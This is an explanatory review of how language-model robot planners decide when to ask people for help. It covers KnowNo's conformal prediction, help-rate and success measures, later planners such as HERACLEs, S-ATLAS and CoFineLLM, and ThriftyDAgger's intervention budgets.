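# Trading robot task success against the burden of human interruptions

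## How robots decide to ask for help, and how success and help are measured

Many robots that take instructions in ordinary language use a language model to plan what to do next, based on the request and a description of the scene. People leave things out of instructions, and language models are often highly confident in wrong guesses. A robot can get around both problems by asking a person whenever it is unsure. It then finishes more tasks as the person intended, but each question takes some of that person's attention, and a robot that asks about everything saves no work. To judge this tradeoff, a designer needs a rule for when the robot asks and a way to count both the tasks it gets right and the questions it asks.

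Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The instruction fits both, but the metal one could wreck the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce KnowNo, a procedure that uses the language model's own scores to decide whether the robot should act or ask. Later planners reuse parts of KnowNo and are compared with it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes its rule as a statistical basis for seeking help, which a confidence cutoff alone would lack.

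### From scores to a question

The language model first writes four different candidate actions for the scene, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal bowl in it. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model to pick the correct option and reads the probability the model gives each letter. Using letters avoids a known bias in which models tend to give long sentences low probability whatever their merit, so scores for whole sentences would mix up length with doubt. When Ren and colleagues tried sentence scores on instructions with vague number words, the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

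These raw scores are not yet something to rely on. A score of 0.6 need not mean that the option is right six times in ten. Conformal prediction, the statistical method at the centre of KnowNo, uses labelled past cases to find out how low the right option's score tends to fall, and then keeps every option that clears that bar. Ren and colleagues drew 400 scenarios for each setting and marked the right option in each, about an hour and a half of work for single-step tasks. For scenario $i$, with scene and instruction $x_i$ and right option $y_i$, they computed

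$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's score for the right option. A high $\kappa_i$ means that the model gave the right answer little credit. The designer now picks the target error level $\varepsilon$, the failure rate that he or she will permit, and sorts the $N$ values of $\kappa$ from smallest to largest. The value at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ is the threshold $\hat q$. In a new scene the robot keeps the options

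$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\},$$

and these make up the prediction set. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot asks, usually in a plain sentence such as "which bowl?". The person picks the right option, or supplies the action if the right answer is "an option not listed here". If the right option is absent from the set, the person halts the robot.

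The method guarantees coverage:

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

This holds because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ positions when ranked among theirs. It therefore falls at or below position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The argument does not require a good language model. A poor model also gives right answers low scores in calibration, which lowers the score an option needs to enter a set. The sets then contain more options, and the robot compensates by asking for help more often.

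Suppose that in 19 calibration scenarios a model gives the correct option these scores, from highest to lowest: 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.31, 0.22, 0.12. With $\varepsilon = 0.20$, the cutoff position in this list is $20 \times 0.80 = 16$. The 16th score is 0.40, so $\hat q = 1 - 0.40 = 0.60$, and an option needs a score of at least 0.40 to stay in the prediction set. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the cutoff position is 18 and the minimum score drops to 0.22.

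In the kitchen example, suppose the model gives 0.62 to the plastic bowl, 0.25 to the metal bowl and 0.13 to the other three options together. At $\varepsilon = 0.20$, only the plastic bowl meets the threshold, so the robot proceeds. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, both bowls meet it, so the robot asks. The question is unnecessary here because the model already ranked the right bowl highest. But if the model had given 0.62 to the metal bowl, the robot would have microwaved metal at $\varepsilon = 0.20$ without asking, and the question at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ would have prevented this. The robot cannot distinguish these two cases, so it has to ask some unnecessary questions to avoid such mistakes.

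A higher $\varepsilon$ lets the designer disregard more of the hardest calibration cases. As $\varepsilon$ falls, those cases come back in and pull the bar down. Every option that was in a set stays there and others may join it, so sets with two or more options become more common and the help rate goes up. (There is one wrinkle. If even the top option misses the bar, the set is empty and the robot has nothing to execute, so a lower $\varepsilon$ can occasionally turn a stop into an action.)

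*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports figures for this from simulated missions in a small grid world, where a language model with about one billion parameters had to fetch and place keys, balls and boxes. The rows below are for the paper's comparison model, which had ordinary training on the task. The share of missions with a question is 100% minus the paper's figure for missions without one.

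| Target error level ε | Average set size | Steps with a help request | Missions with at least one help request | Missions planned correctly, help included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 3.7% | 23.7% | 96.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.08 | 7.2% | 40.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 12.7% | 58.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 14.4% | 62.2% | 98.8% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of questions nearly quadruples, but success rises by less than three percentage points. Success was already well above the guaranteed minimum at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, where the planner was allowed to fail 15% of missions and failed about 4%. A designer who treats $\varepsilon$ as the expected failure rate may therefore make the robot ask many more questions than the job needs.

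### Several steps, and one calibration for many tasks

Most useful tasks take more than one decision. If each step were allowed a 5% error rate and errors were independent, only about 60% of ten-step tasks would succeed. The steps are also not independent, because what the robot sees at step five depends on what it did at step four, so the simple argument for coverage fails.

Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on whole sequences. Each calibration task receives a single score, the lowest that the right action got at any step, and the threshold is set from these scores. The robot applies the same threshold at every step, and $1-\varepsilon$ becomes a lower bound for the whole task. This works because, as long as the right action is in the set, the robot takes it, either on its own or after asking, and so stays on the kind of path that the calibration covered. The drawback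 is that each calibration task's score comes from its hardest step, but the resulting threshold also applies to easy steps.

The coverage formula averages over all possible calibration sets, but a designer who reuses a single set may have drawn an unlucky one, with a threshold that excludes too much. KnowNo therefore calibrates at a level somewhat lower than $\varepsilon$, chosen so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 scenarios and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, that level is roughly 0.11. This margin makes the robot ask some extra questions, and a larger calibration set would eliminate some of them.

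### Small sets and few questions

KnowNo is designed to ask for enough help to reach a target success rate, but as little as possible. To limit help, it seeks to minimise the average size of the prediction set. The proof that it achieves this minimum assumes that the model's scores equal the true probabilities, but the coverage guarantee does not require that assumption.

However, average set size is a poor measure of how many questions a robot asks. Over ten scenes, one planner might produce nine sets with one option and one set with five, which averages 1.4 options and leads to one question. Another might produce seven sets with one option and three with two, which lowers the average to 1.3 but raises the number of questions to three. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave the direct goal of maximizing the number of single-option sets to future work. In *Introspective Planning*,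 Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) take the result about set size to suggest that such robots need the least human intervention, which does not follow.

Statisticians have for years distinguished average set size from the proportion of sets with more than one element, which for a robot is the help rate. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) lists the first as the "N criterion", and *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* (2023) lists the second alongside it as the "M criterion". The two can change by very different amounts. When Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros added a training penalty for wrong options that pass the threshold along with the right one, average set size fell by 2.5% and the step-wise help rate fell by 24%, from 12.7% to 9.7%.

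*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) changes the score that conformal prediction uses, but not the model. The score is derived from an objective that gives a fixed penalty to any set with more than one option, plus a smaller penalty for each option. Adding options to a set that already has two incurs only the smaller penalty, so the method can accept a few large sets in exchange for more single-option sets. On image classification and multiple-choice questions, this made single-option sets more frequent, sometimes by over 20%, with little change in average set size. The paper includes no robot experiments. The larger sets would also be a drawback for a person who has to answer, since a question with five choices takes longer to read than one with two.

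### The measures and where they disagree

Papers on asking robots use overlapping words for different counts. These are the main ones.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Task success rate | Tasks completed as the person intended, with any help included |
| Autonomous success rate | Tasks completed as intended with no help |
| Step-wise help rate | Decisions at which the robot asks |
| Trial-wise help rate | Tasks in which the robot asks at least once |
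| Set size | Average number of options in the prediction set |
| Over-ask rate | Among tasks with a clear instruction, those where the robot is unsure and asks |
| Overstep rate | Among cases where the robot does not ask, those where its choice is wrong or overconfident |
| Silent error rate | Decisions at which the robot takes a wrong action without asking |

A robot's "success rate" can mean several things. In KnowNo's trials with a real arm sorting toy food by a person's tastes, the robot completed 74% of tasks when it could ask for help, and 38% when it was made to act on its top option every time. The share of tasks that the asking robot finished on its own was at most 8%, because it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Quoting any of these three figures as the robot's success rate would mislead nearly everyone who didn't know which definition was used.

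Some papers count a plan as successful when the chosen actions are right, even if the gripper then drops the object. Liang and colleagues count success whenever the robot's set of options includes what the user meant, even if the person still has to pick it out. The CoFineLLM paper reports a "verification rate", the share of missions planned without asking any questions. This rate does not measure whether the plans were right.

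The gap between the step-wise and trial-wise help rates widens as tasks get longer. If the robot independently asks for help with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one question in $T$ steps is $1-(1-p)^T$. At $p = 0.127$, the step-wise rate in the third row of the grid-world table, more than half of six-step missions would include a question. Real questions tend to cluster on hard tasks, so the formula is only a guide. Still, a planner that asks at about one step in eight can require someone to be within reach for most of its missions, and the trial-wise rate may matter more to that person's day.

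Neither a high nor a low help rate is good in itself. A robot should ask when an instruction is ambiguous, and a low help rate may only mean that it guesses a lot. Liang and colleagues therefore introduced the over-ask and overstep rates, and used them to compare several planners on 200 household tasks, many of which involved safety. Two of the planners asked for help in 67.0% and 67.5% of tasks. The one that reasoned step by step from fixed examples asked for help on 10% of the clear instructions and overstepped in 31% of the cases where it was confident. Liang and colleagues' own planner, which first looks up worked explanations of similar cases, asked on 0% of the clear instructions and overstepped in 4% of the cases where it was confident. A robot can also meet its success target while asking at the wrong times. KnowNo, set to a target of 85%, succeeded in 84.5% of tasks, but it asked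 for help on about half of the clear instructions and overstepped in 35% of the cases where it did not ask.

These numbers can also reflect luck. In one KnowNo trial, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there was a top drawer and a middle drawer. Its prediction set contained only the top drawer, so it went ahead without asking, and the person happened to have meant that one. Ren and colleagues point to the language model's bias towards top drawers. The trial counts as a success without help, but the same choice would be wrong for someone who meant the middle drawer.

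### The target error level is not the silent error rate

Setting $\varepsilon = 0.10$ means that the right option should be missing from the prediction set at most 10% of the time, not that one action in ten will be wrong. If the set contains a single option and it is wrong, the robot carries it out, which is a silent error. If the set contains several options and all are wrong, the robot asks for help, and the person sees that none of them will do and halts it. KnowNo counts both cases as failed tasks, although only the silent error involves a wrong action that could cause damage, for example to a microwave.

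Silent errors as a share of all decisions therefore stay at or below $\varepsilon$:

$$P\big(y \notin C(x),\ |C(x)| = 1\big) \;\le\; P\big(y \notin C(x)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

A person who sees the robot act without asking wants a different number, the chance that this particular action is wrong. This chance equals the silent error rate divided by the share of decisions the robot takes alone, and it can be well above $\varepsilon$. Suppose a robot with $\varepsilon = 0.10$ faces 100 single-step tasks, asks for help in 80 and acts alone in 20. The right option is missing in ten tasks. In four of them the robot asks and the person halts it, and in the other six it acts alone and makes a silent error. Silent errors therefore occur in 6% of all tasks and 30% of the tasks the robot does alone.

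Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work this out for problems with two possible answers. There a set with both answers is always right and an empty set always wrong, so whatever error is left must fall on the single-answer sets. For a predictor that errs at a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, the error rate among those sets is

$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(|C| = 0)}{P(|C| = 1)}.$$

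With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, no empty sets and a robot that acts alone a fifth of the time, the expression comes to 50%. This is a worst case for a planner with five options, which can do better because a person sees some of the sets that miss the correct option. The same paper finds that earlier work used several conflicting formulas for this rate, none quite right for a predictor that, like KnowNo's, is calibrated once in advance.

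The household tests by Liang and colleagues allow a rough check on KnowNo. The user's intent was missing from the set in 15.5% of tasks. The robot acted without asking in 22.5% of tasks and overstepped in 35% of those, or about 8% of all tasks. Since overstepping includes overconfident choices that happened to be right, silent errors were at most about half of the misses. In the other misses, the robot asked a person, who could stop it. But when the robot acted alone, its overstep rate was more than double the designer's 15% target.

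Lowering $\varepsilon$ does not reliably improve that last figure, because it reduces both the number of solo actions and the number of errors among them. For one planner in the same study, the overstep rate on ambiguous tasks hardly fell as the target success rate rose.

### When the guarantee holds

The floor of $1-\varepsilon$ depends on conditions that a real kitchen may not meet. In particular, new tasks have to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Tests that break this condition have had mixed results so far. Liang and colleagues gave KnowNo 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions at a target of 85%; it reached 80% with the older language model GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros moved their grid-world planner from keys and balls to traffic cones and fire hydrants without recalibrating, and the comparison model still planned 95.1%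 of missions correctly against a target of 95%. Both tests changed the objects but kept the general type of task, which is a fairly mild change.

The robot also has to perceive the scene correctly and carry out its chosen action. In KnowNo's office-kitchen trials, 87% of plans were correct, but the low-level controller executed its movements successfully only about 86% of the time, so the robot completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target. In the food-sorting trials, the object detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues kept such pairs out of the same scene. A robot in someone's home may encounter those pairs together, and asking a person about the plan would not catch the detector's mistake.

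Finally, the person has to answer correctly. The proof that coverage leads to task success assumes that the person chooses the right option whenever it is in the set, and KnowNo leaves human error to future work. Some newer test set-ups drop this assumption. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a scripted helper names the true cause of a failure with probability 0.80, says something unhelpful with probability 0.15 and names a wrong cause with probability 0.05. If the person can choose wrongly, a task can fail even when the right option is in the set, so $\varepsilon$ no longer caps the failure rate. Lowering $\varepsilon$ for safety also makes the robot ask more often, so more of its decisions depend on human answers, whose reliability nobody has calibrated.

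## Tests with helpers who always answer correctly

The experiments on KnowNo and its successors assume that the person always picks the right option. Any failed plan must then come from the planner, which makes it easier to see why one robot needs more help than another. Most of the numbers come from planners that ran on language models from 2024 or earlier, such as Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the help rates don't predict how much help a robot built now would need. The reasons the rates rose or fell are probably less outdated.

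### Moving along the curve

Ren and colleagues simulated a robot arm at a table with three blocks and three bowls. Each instruction was unclear because it used either an odd name for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a vague number ("a few blocks") or a vague position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). As the researchers lowered the target error level ε from 0.25 to 0.01, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help more often.

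Plotting success against help rate gives a curve for each planner. Changing ε only moves the robot along its curve, so it succeeds more often by asking more questions. To get the same success with fewer questions, the designer has to change something else, such as the language model, the scores or the size of each decision.

Simple Set, one of the methods compared with KnowNo in these tests, uses the same scores but treats them as accurate probabilities. It starts with the highest-scoring option and adds others until the scores sum to at least 1 − ε. If the plastic bowl scores 0.62 and the metal bowl 0.25, then at ε = 0.15 the set includes both, because the plastic bowl's score alone is below the required 0.85 and the two together reach 0.87. Across the range of ε, KnowNo balanced task success against requests for help better than Simple Set did. Its advantage grew as the instructions became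 more ambiguous, and at some success levels it reduced the help rate by as much as 24%.

Another competing method, Ensemble Set, runs the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counts how often it picks each option. This worked well at higher values of ε, but in some scenes none of the 20 runs picked the right option. That option then scored zero, so lowering ε did not bring it into the set, and success stopped improving even when the robot asked for more help. Ren and colleagues also tried having the model state whether it was certain. This did well at some success levels, but it gives the designer no setting to adjust.

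### What the questions achieved on real robots

Ren and colleagues then compared KnowNo with Simple Set on two robots. A robot arm sorted three food items per trial at ε = 0.25, and a mobile robot carried out single requests in an office kitchen at ε = 0.15.

| Trial | Planner | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
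| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

The planners have equal planning success because Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo in simulation, which meant giving it an ε of 0.42 in the sorting task. With the same ε as KnowNo, Simple Set would have asked for help at 87% of steps, and the comparison would have made KnowNo look better than it was. Planners with the same ε can have very different success rates, so a fair comparison of help rates holds success constant.

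Help made a large difference in both trials, but much of the sorting robot's uncertainty came from how the researchers set up the task. It was given only some of the person's food preferences, so even a perfect language model would have had to ask about the rest. In another test, with a two-armed robot, Ren and colleagues made every instruction ambiguous. For example, someone asked the robot to pass a mango without saying which side they were standing on. The robot asked for help in 92% of the simulated cases and planned correctly in 84%. In ten trials on the real arms, it asked nine times and succeeded nine times. These rates don't indicate how often the same robot would ask in an ordinary home.

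### A better language model

Ren and colleagues reran the kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. Planning success stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of the options they stood for, and KnowNo compensated for the poorer scores by triggering more requests for help.

A version of PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions reduced the average set size from 2.22 to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67%. It mostly shrank sets of three or four options, but not to a single option.

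Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two collections of household tasks. On the collection that stressed safety, switching to GPT-4 cut the help rate from 94.0% to 77.5%, while success stayed at 84.5%. On the other, the help rate fell only from 74.5% to 72.0%, and success stayed at 83.0%.

KnowNo was also tested on one set of only clear instructions and another of only ambiguous ones. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 cut the help rate from 67.0% to 36.5% on the clear instructions, but only from 86.5% to 85.5% on the ambiguous ones, although success on those rose from 84.5% to 93.5%. If someone asks for "that soda" when there is a Coke and a Pepsi on the counter, a stronger model still can't tell which one they mean. As models improve, the help rate should therefore approach the share of requests that are truly ambiguous, which may be well above zero.

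A stronger model can also change which method is best. Prompt Set, which has the model list the options it considers valid without calibration, did worst in Ren and colleagues' tabletop tests with PaLM 2. On Liang and colleagues' second collection, with GPT-4, its set included the intended option 90.0% of the time and the robot asked for help in 65.5% of tasks, compared with 83.0% and 72.0% for KnowNo. Prompt Set did better on both measures, though it offers no guarantee and no way to set the success rate.

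### Better scores from the same model

Liang and colleagues propose introspective planning, which is meant to improve a given model's judgments. For each of 400 training tasks, they give the model the scene, the options and the valid answers, and have it explain why those answers are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the robot retrieves the three most similar tasks with their explanations and adds them to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new options before it answers. In the direct version, the model lists the options that fit, and the robot asks for help if more than one fits. In the calibrated version, conformal prediction builds the set of options from the model's scores, as in KnowNo.

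The percentages that Liang and colleagues published for their second collection fit a mix of 63 clear instructions and 137 ambiguous ones. From these counts, we can work out how each planner divided its questions between the two kinds.

| Planner and model | Success | Help rate | Questions on 63 clear instructions | Questions on 137 ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 39 | 110 |
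| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 83.0% | 72.0% | 30 | 114 |
| Introspective, calibrated, GPT-4 | 83.0% | 60.5% | 2 | 119 |
| Introspective, direct, GPT-4 | 99.5% | 68.5% | 2 | 135 |

The top three rows have the same success rate. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed nine unnecessary questions and added four useful ones. Introspection then removed 28 more unnecessary questions and added five useful ones.

The direct version came close to ideal behaviour on these tasks. It asked more questions than the calibrated version, but all the extra questions concerned ambiguous instructions. Liang and colleagues describe conformal prediction as more conservative. That description fits its sets, which included options that did not match the instruction in 34.5% of cases, against 9.0% for the direct version. But at the 85% target, the calibrated version asked less often than the direct version in three of the four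 combinations of model and task collection. The exception was GPT-3.5 on the safety tasks, where the calibrated version asked in 71.5% of cases and the direct version in 69.0%.

With GPT-4 on the safety tasks, the calibrated version had a help rate of 63.0%, against 67.5% for the direct version. Yet it asked on 6.4% of the clear instructions and the direct version asked on none. (These figures need some caution. One planner's over-ask rate of 1.3% implies at least 75 clear instructions among the 200 tasks. That leaves at most 125 ambiguous ones, but the direct version asked 135 questions.)

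The calibrated version can ask less and also do worse because, with a target of 85%, its threshold may leave out the intended option in up to 15% of tasks. Some ambiguous instructions then end up with a single option. A designer could raise the target, but the robot would ask more questions. The direct version has no such setting. Its 99.5% is the result GPT-4 achieved on this collection, and the same method scored 96.5% on the safety tasks.

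### Smaller decisions

Making each decision easier can also reduce how much help a robot needs. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a person writes a mission as a set of plain-language errands joined by a formula in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. The formula might require the robot to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered an apple or a drink. A conventional planning program picks the next errand, and the language model only has to work out the steps for that errand. If the model is uncertain, the system, HERACLEs, first looks for another errand that would also advance the mission. If there is none, it asks a person for help.

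Wang, Tong and colleagues directly tested the effect of splitting. They wrote the same mission, delivering four objects in any order, in four equivalent ways. The average help rate was 10% with a separate errand for each object, 35% with two deliveries merged into one errand, 50% with three merged, and 85% when the language model had to plan all four together. The model (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters) and the 90% success target were the same throughout. Each average covers only ten trials, but the differences are large.

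The same pattern appears when robots cannot ask for help. With GPT-3.5, HERACLEs planned 96% of single-errand missions correctly, and so did SayCan, an earlier planner that gives the language model the whole mission at once. For missions with four to six errands, HERACLEs planned 93% correctly and SayCan 14%.

Splitting a mission shifts some work to the person, who has to write the errands and the formula that connects them before the robot starts. The help rate doesn't include this work. Wang, Tong and colleagues note that the version with all four deliveries in one errand is the easiest for a user to write, but it also had the highest help rate.

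If each robot in a team can choose from 28 actions, a central planner must consider 784 combinations for two robots and more than 20,000 for three. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) avoid this in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* with a planner called S-ATLAS. The robots choose one after another, each with a record of what the others have already chosen, so the language model never chooses from more than 28 options at a time.

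The table gives help rates at two success targets. For S-ATLAS, the rates are shares of individual robots' decisions in simulated household missions with one to 15 robots. The HERACLEs paper does not state the unit of its help rate. The KnowNo and HERACLEs figures come from the same 111 missions.

| Planner | Language model | Help rate, 90% target | Help rate, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 81% | 87% |
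| KnowNo | Llama 3, 8 billion | 67% | 71% |
| HERACLEs | Llama 2, 13 billion | 9% | 12% |
| HERACLEs | Llama 3, 8 billion | 20% | 24% |
| S-ATLAS | Llama 2, 7 billion | 25% | 40% |
| S-ATLAS | Llama 3, 8 billion | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| S-ATLAS | GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

There is a clue to the missing unit. With Llama 2 and a 90% target, the help procedure raised HERACLEs' success from 81.3% to 93.3% of missions. If a person's answer rescued each of the extra missions, at least 12% of missions included a question, which is more than the reported 9%. The help rate therefore probably counts decisions. (It could still count missions if switching errands rescued some of them without anyone's help.)

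The results with the two Llama models also show that a more accurate planner may ask for help more often. Without help, HERACLEs planned 89.7% of missions correctly with Llama 3 and 81.3% with Llama 2, yet it asked about twice as often with Llama 3. This is probably because the correct action can score very low in the hardest calibration cases, even if the model's top choice is usually right. Wang, Tong and colleagues used 20 calibration missions for each test mission. At a 90% target, the second-hardest mission sets the threshold, so two hard missions can make the robot ask for help on many easy steps. KnowNo asked less often with Llama 3 than with Llama 2 on the same missions, so the effect depends on the planner as well as the model.

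How much the help rate rises when ε is lowered also depends on the curve. Raising the target from 90% to 95% added 15 percentage points to the help rate of S-ATLAS with the weakest model, but less than four with GPT-3.5. For HERACLEs with GPT-3.5, raising the target from 95% to 97% increased the help rate only from 2.56% to 2.70%. A designer with a good planner can therefore set a stricter target than one with a poor planner before help requests become too frequent.

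Wang, He and Kantaros also compared S-ATLAS with a central planner for two robots. At a 90% target with Llama 2, S-ATLAS had a help rate of 29% and the central planner 88%. With Llama 3, the rates were 8% and 30%. The comparison slightly favors S-ATLAS, because it makes two decisions at each time step and the central planner makes one. Even if its requests for help never fell in the same time step, S-ATLAS would ask for help in at most 58% of time steps with Llama 2 and 16% with Llama 3, still well below the central planner's rates.

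A low rate of questions per decision can still mean frequent interruptions for the person supervising a team. At 4.4% per decision, a team of 15 robots would produce at least one question in about half of all time steps, if the questions were independent. Wang, He and Kantaros suggest that robots could settle some doubts among themselves by choosing again in a different order. They tried this on five cases in which a robot was unsure, and it resolved the doubt in two. In one of these, a robot could not decide between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that held it. When another robot chose first, the unsure robot went to the fridge.

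### Planners from 2025 and 2026

The planners so far take a trained model and calibrate it afterwards. CoFineLLM, which appeared in late 2025, makes the help rate part of the training. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros add a penalty to the usual training objective. For a step where the right action scores $p_y$, the best wrong action scores $p_{\max}$ and the threshold is $\delta$, the penalty is

$$\mathbf{1}(p_y \ge \delta)\,\max(p_{\max} - \delta,\ 0).$$

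Suppose the threshold is 0.22, the right action scores 0.62 and the best wrong action scores 0.25. The penalty of 0.03 pushes the wrong action's score down until that action drops out of the set and the robot no longer has to ask. If the right action scores below 0.22, the penalty is zero, so ordinary training can correct the answer first. The program recalculates the threshold at regular intervals because the scores shift during training. The published procedure uses a smooth version of the on-off term so that training can use its slope.

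This comparison isolates the effect of changing the curve fairly well, since both models have the same design and the same 95% target. The fall from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps is useful but much smaller than the gain from splitting the four-object delivery.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction at a level closer to the robot's movements. The robot generates several candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, then judges which actions suit the task, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for its scores. The calibration score penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option. Other things being equal, this should enlarge the prediction sets when several actions would do, and lead to more questions than a rule that needs only one suitable option.

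The help rates in these studies can't be compared to measure progress from 2023 to 2025. KnowNo's 67% is a share of single kitchen requests, many of them deliberately ambiguous, while CoFineLLM's 9.7% is a share of steps in a grid world. Measuring progress would require testing old and new models on the same tasks at the same success rate, as Liang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The helper in these tests

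When the helper always answers correctly, each extra question either corrects the plan or leaves it unchanged, so the success curves rise with the help rate by construction. A robot that asked at every step would get a near-perfect planning score. Its only penalty would be a high help rate, which counts all questions equally, whether the person was free or busy and whether the question was the first of the day or the fiftieth.

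Testing with a helper who always answers correctly also hides bad questions. On Liang and colleagues' safety-critical tasks, KnowNo's prediction sets contained an unsafe option 64% of the time, compared with 6% for direct introspective planning. KnowNo still scored 83% for success because the score requires only that the set include the intended option. A tired person who picks quickly from a list could choose the unsafe option, and the planner would carry it out.

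People can invalidate the guarantee even when they answer correctly. KnowNo's proof for tasks with several steps assumes that when two options are acceptable, such as a Coke and a Sprite, the person picks the one the model scored higher. Someone who picks a lower-scored Sprite because they prefer it may send the robot into a sequence of steps that its calibration did not cover. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of score and ask the person to take the highest acceptable one.

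Calibration also takes someone's time. Labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took about four hours, and Ren and colleagues expect that a future home robot could collect such examples by asking its user. The user would then have answered hundreds of questions before the first one that counts towards the help rate, and these tests don't measure how patient the user would still be.

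## Systems that limit the number of questions in advance

The planners described so far start from a success target and ask as often as they must to reach it, whether or not anyone has time to answer. A designer can instead fix how much help a person will give, then look for the robot that succeeds most often within that limit. The designer then knows roughly how much help the robot will use, but the success rate varies.

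Much of the research on this design comes from imitation learning, where a robot learns a task by copying a person's demonstrations. Such a robot often fails in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. In interactive versions, a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble, steers it for a while and hands control back, and the robot learns from these corrections too. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, present a version in which the designer specifies how often the robot may ask for such an intervention. (DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an older method that many of these systems extend.)

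### What an intervention costs

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

$B$ is the expected time that the robot takes from the person during one episode, or attempt at the task. $C$ is the expected number of interventions in an episode. $L$ is the context-switch latency for each intervention, which is the time the person needs to stop other work, reach the controls and understand what the robot is doing, plus the time to switch back afterwards. $I$ is the expected number of actions that the person takes in each intervention. Time is measured in steps, and in each step the robot or the person performs one action.

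Suppose a person has to perform 18 actions to get a robot through a task, and each intervention adds 10 steps for switching. Dividing those actions into six interventions of three takes 6 × (10 + 3) = 78 steps, while dividing them into two interventions of nine takes 2 × (10 + 9) = 38 steps. The formula measures only time, not irritation, and it gives the tenth interruption the same weight as the first.

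### From a budget to a threshold

Training a robot under a direct ceiling on $B$ is difficult, so ThriftyDAgger limits the number of interventions instead. This substitute is reasonable if switching takes the human much longer than helping. The designer sets an intervention budget α, the share of steps at which the robot should request help. With α = 0.01, the robot should make one request per hundred steps.

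The robot scores each situation for novelty and risk. To measure novelty, it compares the actions proposed by five neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the person's demonstrations. If the proposed actions differ widely, the situation is probably unlike anything in the training data. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. The robot needs both scores because a familiar step, such as lowering a ring over a tight peg, can still be easy to get wrong.

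The program then sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores from situations the robot has already been in, so that a share α of those scores exceeds it. With 2,000 past situations and α = 0.01, only the 20 highest scores exceed each threshold. The robot asks for help when either score exceeds its threshold, and the program recalculates the thresholds after every episode.

This makes the thresholds relative to the robot's own record. The robot asks about its worst 1% of situations even if it could handle most of them, and doesn't ask about its second-worst 1% even if it needs help there too. The quantile also controls only the average rate of requests. If someone moves the robot to a room full of unfamiliar objects, far more than 1% of situations may pass the novelty threshold, and the method doesn't stop the extra requests.

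Using two scores can also push the rate above the budget. In a simulated peg-insertion task with α = 0.01, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as approximately within the budget, but risk triggers a request only when novelty has not, so the rates add up to 1.94%, nearly double the intended rate. The robot also exceeded the budget during training. Counting only the steps under its control, it made 84 requests in 5,847 steps of peg insertion (1.4%), 27 in 1,153 steps of cable routing (2.3%) and 153 in 5,804 steps of block stacking (2.6%). A designer who wants at most 1% in total could give each score a budget of 0.5%.

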